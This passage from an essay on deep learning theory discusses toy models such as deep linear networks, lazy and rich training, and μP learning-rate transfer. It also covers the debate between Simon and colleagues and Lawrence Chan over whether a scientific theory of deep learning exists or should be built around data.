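The second premise looks odd at first, because people who train a neural network know every equation involved. Simon and colleagues write that "nothing about the learning process is hidden," since the architecture, data, loss and update rule are all explicit and researchers can record every weight and activation. They attribute the difficulty to complexity.

If gradient descent counts as a framework theory, every small network trained by gradient descent is embedded in it, because the update rule holds exactly. This technically meets the definition, but the astronomer's theory was useful because it could also be used to calculate the effects of what a simple model leaves out. The motion of three bodies that attract each other also has no general exact solution, yet astronomers can show that Jupiter's effect on the Earth is small and calculate it to high accuracy. There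 is no general method for calculating how adding a nonlinear step to every layer changes a network's training.

A closer parallel is the MIT bag model in physics, which treats a particle such as a proton as a small bag in which quarks move freely but that they cannot escape. Quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong nuclear force, is well confirmed, but at low energies physicists can solve it only with large computer simulations that are hard to follow. The bag model was inspired by this theory but is not a special case of it. Reutlinger and colleagues leave open what kind of understanding such models give. Many toy models of neural networks seem to be in a similar position, since their inventors know the exact equations for the large network but can't derive the toy model from them.

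The update rule is also incomplete in a way that Newton's theory of gravity is not. It contains the slope of the loss, which depends on the training data, and we have no general description of what text or photographs are like. Without such a description, gradient descent is like Kuhn's example of f = ma without the forces specified.

### Learning one pattern at a time

For deep linear networks, the equations of training do have useful solutions. Take the network with two weights and output w₂w₁x again, but let the correct product be s, and write u for the current product w₁w₂. Under gradient flow, the earlier equation for the error becomes

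τ du/dt = (w₁² + w₂²)(s − u)

where the constant τ sets the unit of time and is larger when the learning rate is smaller.

If the two weights start out equal, the conservation law for gradient flow keeps them equal. Both squares are then equal to u, so

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

This is the logistic equation of population growth, with s as the largest possible population. Its solution, starting from u₀, is

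u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st/τ))

and u reaches half of s at the time

t = (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1)

Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that a deep linear network with many inputs and outputs can behave like a collection of these small networks. The correlations between its inputs and the correct outputs split into independent patterns, called modes, each with a strength s. For example, if a network learns the properties of plants and animals, the difference between plants and animals belongs to a strong mode because it affects many properties at once, while the difference between a robin and a canary belongs to a weaker one. Under the right conditions, each mode follows the equation above independently of the others.

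Let τ = 1, and let two modes with strengths 4 and 1 both start from u = 0.01. The table gives the share of each mode that the network has learned.

| Time | Mode of strength 4 | Mode of strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 3% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 4% |
| 1.5 | 99.8% | 17% |
| 2.3 | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 100% | 97% |

The network finishes learning the strong mode before it has learned much of the weak one. The loss drops quickly, stays nearly level for a while and then drops again, although the data and the learning rate have not changed.

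Depth causes this order. A single-layer linear network follows τ du/dt = s − u, and starting from near zero it learns half of a mode by a time of about 0.69, whatever the mode's strength. With two layers, each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other weight, so growth is very slow while both are small. A strong mode gets through this phase sooner. Smaller starting weights increase the difference. If u starts ten times smaller, the half-learning time rises by about 0.29 for the strong mode and 1.15 for the weak one.

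The result depends on several idealisations besides linearity. The inputs must be uncorrelated and equally variable, the weights must start out aligned with the modes, and the training steps must be infinitely small. A linear network also cannot learn XOR.

Some of this behaviour still appears in nonlinear networks. Simon and colleagues cite experiments in which these networks learn simpler functions before more complex ones, which resembles the order in the table. They also report that small starting weights, greater depth, noisier training steps and weight decay strengthen the tendency to learn some parts of a task before others. One hypothesis is that this tendency helps networks do well on new data. For example, if the weak mode in the table were only noise, stopping training at time 1.5 would capture nearly all of the strong mode and leave out most of the noise.

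The times in the table do not apply to nonlinear networks, because researchers have no general way to divide a nonlinear task into modes and measure their strengths. For these networks, the equation is therefore a how-possibly explanation of learning simple things first. Räz describes how mathematicians try to improve on such explanations by extending results on shallow linear networks to deep and nonlinear ones. He sees a similar pattern in proofs that neural networks can approximate any continuous function. Such a proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them, and early versions needed a number of parameters that grew exponentially with the size of the input. Later work has brought these results closer to practice. As with autonomous models elsewhere, though, each improvement takes a new proof or experiment, because no general theory guides the corrections.

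### Lazy and rich training

Networks can also learn simple things first for a different reason. Suppose training has to change the output of a network with one hidden layer of n neurons by 1. If the output is the sum of the neurons' contributions divided by √n, as in the proof about wide random networks, each contribution needs to change by only 1/√n when all of them change in the same direction. With 10,000 neurons, that is 0.01. If the output is the sum divided by n, each contribution has to change by 1, however many neurons there are.

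Dividing by √n leads to lazy training, in which the weights of a very wide network barely move, but their small changes add up to a large change in the output. Dividing by n leads to rich training, in which the neurons change substantially and can come to represent new features of the data.

Lazy networks are much easier to analyse. Since the weights stay close to their starting values θ₀, a straight-line approximation describes the network well throughout training:

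f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

This approximation is linear in the weights θ, although it can be a complicated function of the input x. Training then amounts to a form of linear regression with fixed features, and theorists can often predict how well the network will do on new data. But because the features are fixed, the approximation leaves out feature learning, and it often overestimates how much data a real network needs.

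Width is not essential to the distinction. Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues showed that multiplying a network's output by a constant can have the same effect. Simon and colleagues repeated the experiment by training a network of 200 neurons to imitate one with three. The loss fell whether the multiplier was 0.1 or 30, but at 0.1 the weights grew and gathered around the directions of the three neurons, while at 30 they hardly moved.

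A lazy network learns simple functions first because its fixed features favour them, while a deep linear network that starts with small weights learns strong modes first because they grow faster. One could tell these two toy models of the same observation apart by doubling the size of one pattern in the correct outputs. In the deep linear network, doubling a mode's strength from 1 to 2 reduces the time to half-learn it from 2.3 to 1.3. In a lazy network trained with squared error, the time would stay the same, since the learning speed depends on the fixed features and not on the size of the target.

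A result about lazy networks may therefore not apply to a rich network with the same architecture. Large language models might need both theories, because they clearly learn features during pre-training, but Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning them is close to lazy.

### Transferring learning rates across widths

The main practical success of this theory concerns the learning rate. If it is too low, training takes too long, and if it is too high, the loss can diverge. Developers can find a good value by trying many, but this is too expensive for their largest models. They would prefer to tune a narrow model and use the same value for a wide one. This fails with the usual way of setting up a network, because the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider.

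A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that a neuron receives n inputs of about size 1, and that one training step moves every weight by about η in the direction that raises the neuron's total. (Adam, a widely used optimizer, makes steps of roughly this kind, whose size depends little on how steep the loss is.) The total then changes by about

nη

At a width of 1,000 and η = 0.001, the change is about 1. At a width of 8,000 with the same η, it is about 8, which could disrupt everything the network has learned. To keep the change at about 1, η has to be eight times smaller.

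Greg Yang and colleagues worked this out systematically in a series of papers called Tensor Programs. They wrote the learning rate for each type of weight as

η = η₀ × (width)^c

and asked which exponents c keep training stable and useful as the width goes to infinity. Every choice that neither blows up nor stops the network from learning gives either fixed features or features that change, much like lazy and rich training. The setting with the most feature learning is called the maximal update parameterization, or μP. For the weights in the calculation above, c is −1 with Adam. Once these exponents are in place, η₀ should have nearly the same best value at every width.

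Experiments support this prediction. Yang and colleagues trained transformers of several widths on text from Wikipedia. With the standard set-up, the best learning rate fell as width increased, while under μP it stayed nearly constant. Later work extended the approach to networks of different depths.

The theory shows how to correct a result from a small network before using it on a wider one, which is much of what Newtonian mechanics does for the astronomer. But Simon and colleagues note that the proofs concern infinitely wide networks and don't fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary widths. How well it works there depends on how fast the best settings stop changing as networks get wider. Some studies suggest that a few statistics of the weight matrices converge quickly and largely determine the best settings, but this has not yet been proved.

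A similar result holds for batch size, the number of examples in each training step. For plain gradient descent on random batches, doubling both the batch size and the learning rate while halving the number of steps usually gives nearly the same training run. For Adam, in theory, the learning rate should grow only with the square root of the batch size. Going from 256 examples to 1,024 therefore means multiplying the learning rate by four for plain gradient descent and by two for Adam.

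These rules are about how to train a network, and someone could follow all of them without knowing anything about the circuits that result.

### The dispute over a theory of deep learning

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues argued that results like these are the beginnings of a scientific theory, which they call learning mechanics. They want it to predict coarse quantities such as the loss from the equations of training, as statistical mechanics predicts the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. Their evidence includes solvable networks, infinite limits, measured laws, rules for setting learning rates, and similarities between networks of different designs.

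A conjecture by Simon and colleagues, the discretization hypothesis, would do most to fill the gap described in the sceptical argument. It holds that finite networks approximate infinite ones, just as a weather simulation on a grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. A finer grid is more accurate and takes more computation, and on this hypothesis the same is true of a wider or deeper network. If the hypothesis is true, theorists could solve the infinite case and then estimate the error for any finite network. Simon and colleagues say that a general benefit of finite size would refute it if people could not get that benefit in any other way. Nobody has yet proved the hypothesis or even stated it precisely.

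They also concede that deep linear networks have realistic training dynamics but compute only linear functions, while lazy networks compute nonlinear functions but have unrealistically simple dynamics. A few special models combine nonlinear functions with nonlinear dynamics, but they concede that each covers only a small part of what real networks do. They answer the objection that such theory is far too primitive to explain a language model by arguing that partial theories can be useful before there is a complete one, as the learning-rate rules already are.

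The AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan (2026), in *Quick Paper Review*, found their case for some theory stronger than their case that it would be broad or useful. He thought the field had mostly explained existing observations. He accepted μP as an exception, but said that people could have found such rules by experiment or from a simple model, and that engineers had told him academic theories of this kind were not useful for large language models. He also objected that learning mechanics does not try to discover which algorithm a particular network has learned, so even if it succeeded completely, it would not be a theory of all of deep learning.

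A few days later, Chan partly changed his mind in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. He had thought of μP as the achievement of one brilliant person, but on rereading the literature he found that Yang had built on earlier work at Google about how signals pass through deep random networks. He now saw the research on infinite width as a cumulative tradition that had made predictions confirmed by experiments. He still thought it was far from explaining why networks do well on new data or which features they learn.

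Chan's objection about algorithms is right for large models but less so for small ones. Simon and colleagues cite several papers that derive, from the training process, why networks that learn modular addition represent numbers as waves. Judging the second premise separately for each question therefore seems more accurate than accepting or rejecting it as a whole. A fairly well-confirmed theory describes how the best learning rate changes with width, and a toy model of that question can be embedded in it. But researchers studying how a language model stores facts or completes a sentence have no theory they could use to determine which simplifications are safe.

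How much this matters depends on what one expects from a young science. A commenter on another of Chan's essays, *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, compared the situation to trying to understand the Sun with early twentieth-century physics. Physicists could explain the hydrogen atom and a few limiting cases, but they couldn't explain most of what they observed until they had worked out more of the physics. On this view, it is a mistake to dismiss small solvable cases for explaining so little of the whole.

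Chan replied that by the 1930s physicists knew far more about the Sun than theorists know about deep learning. Physicists knew from the Sun's spectrum that it consists largely of hydrogen and helium, and they knew that four hydrogen nuclei weigh about 0.7% more than one helium nucleus, which suggested where the energy comes from. Scaling laws resemble the statistical relations that astronomers had found between the mass and brightness of stars, but he saw at most a very rudimentary account of how training produces capable networks, which would be the counterpart to the Sun's energy source. The comparison supports patience with toy models, but it doesn't show that the current ones are the right pieces of a theory.

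### A theory of data

*The paper that killed deep learning theory* is about a 2016 experiment by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, who gave the photographs in CIFAR-10 random labels and trained ordinary image classifiers on them. The networks learned the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as with the true labels. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, a network memorised 95.2% of the random labels.

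This was a serious problem for the theory of the time, which tried to guarantee that

error on new data ≤ error on training data + penalty

where the penalty depended on how flexible the whole class of networks was. CIFAR-10 has ten categories, so a network trained on random labels is wrong about 90% of the time on new pictures, although its training error is close to zero. The penalty must therefore be at least about 90 percentage points. The same penalty applies when the labels are true, because the networks and the training method are the same. For a network that classifies nearly every new photograph correctly, the theory could then guarantee only that its error would not exceed 90% or more.

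An explanation of why networks do well on new data therefore has to mention a feature of the data that differs between true and random labels. Räz likewise allows that the explanation may describe the kinds of data on which deep networks succeed.

In the comments on Chan's review, one reader went further and argued that the missing theory is mainly a theory of data. Theorists have developed sophisticated accounts of training, but these have had little to do with the most capable language models, so the reader inferred that the important complexity lies elsewhere. Writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but nobody has a principled way to work out such similarities from the tasks' loss functions.

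Chan doubted the inference, because the failure of one kind of theory is not evidence that another kind will succeed, and there may be no compact explanation to find. He also pointed out that success on new data depends on the learner as well as the data, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of text. He thought the toy models of superposition, though simple, had arguably been more productive than all of deep learning theory, because they led to sparse autoencoders, variants of which at least one leading AI company uses in production. But a toy model can be productive and still lack a theory that would justify its idealisations.

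The question also matters to scientists who use networks to study something else. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (Beisbart, 2025) examines when deep networks can give people explanatory understanding of the world. In one well-known case, a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were at risk of dying learned to associate asthma with lower risk. Asthma is dangerous for pneumonia patients, but hospitals had given those with asthma more intensive care. Räz expects an explanation of why networks succeed on new data to help show when they rely on misleading patterns like this one. The explanation would have to include which features the network uses and why training favoured them. A guarantee of accuracy on new patients from the same hospitals would not be enough, because the pattern would hold for them too.

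Simon and colleagues think deep learning needs both a theory of data and a theory of how networks learn from it. The deep linear network shows how the two could fit together. Under Saxe and colleagues' assumptions, the data affect training only through the modes and their strengths s, and the equation for u then gives when the network learns each mode. Simon and colleagues suspect a small set of statistics might play a similar role for realistic networks, and they list finding those statistics among the field's open problems.
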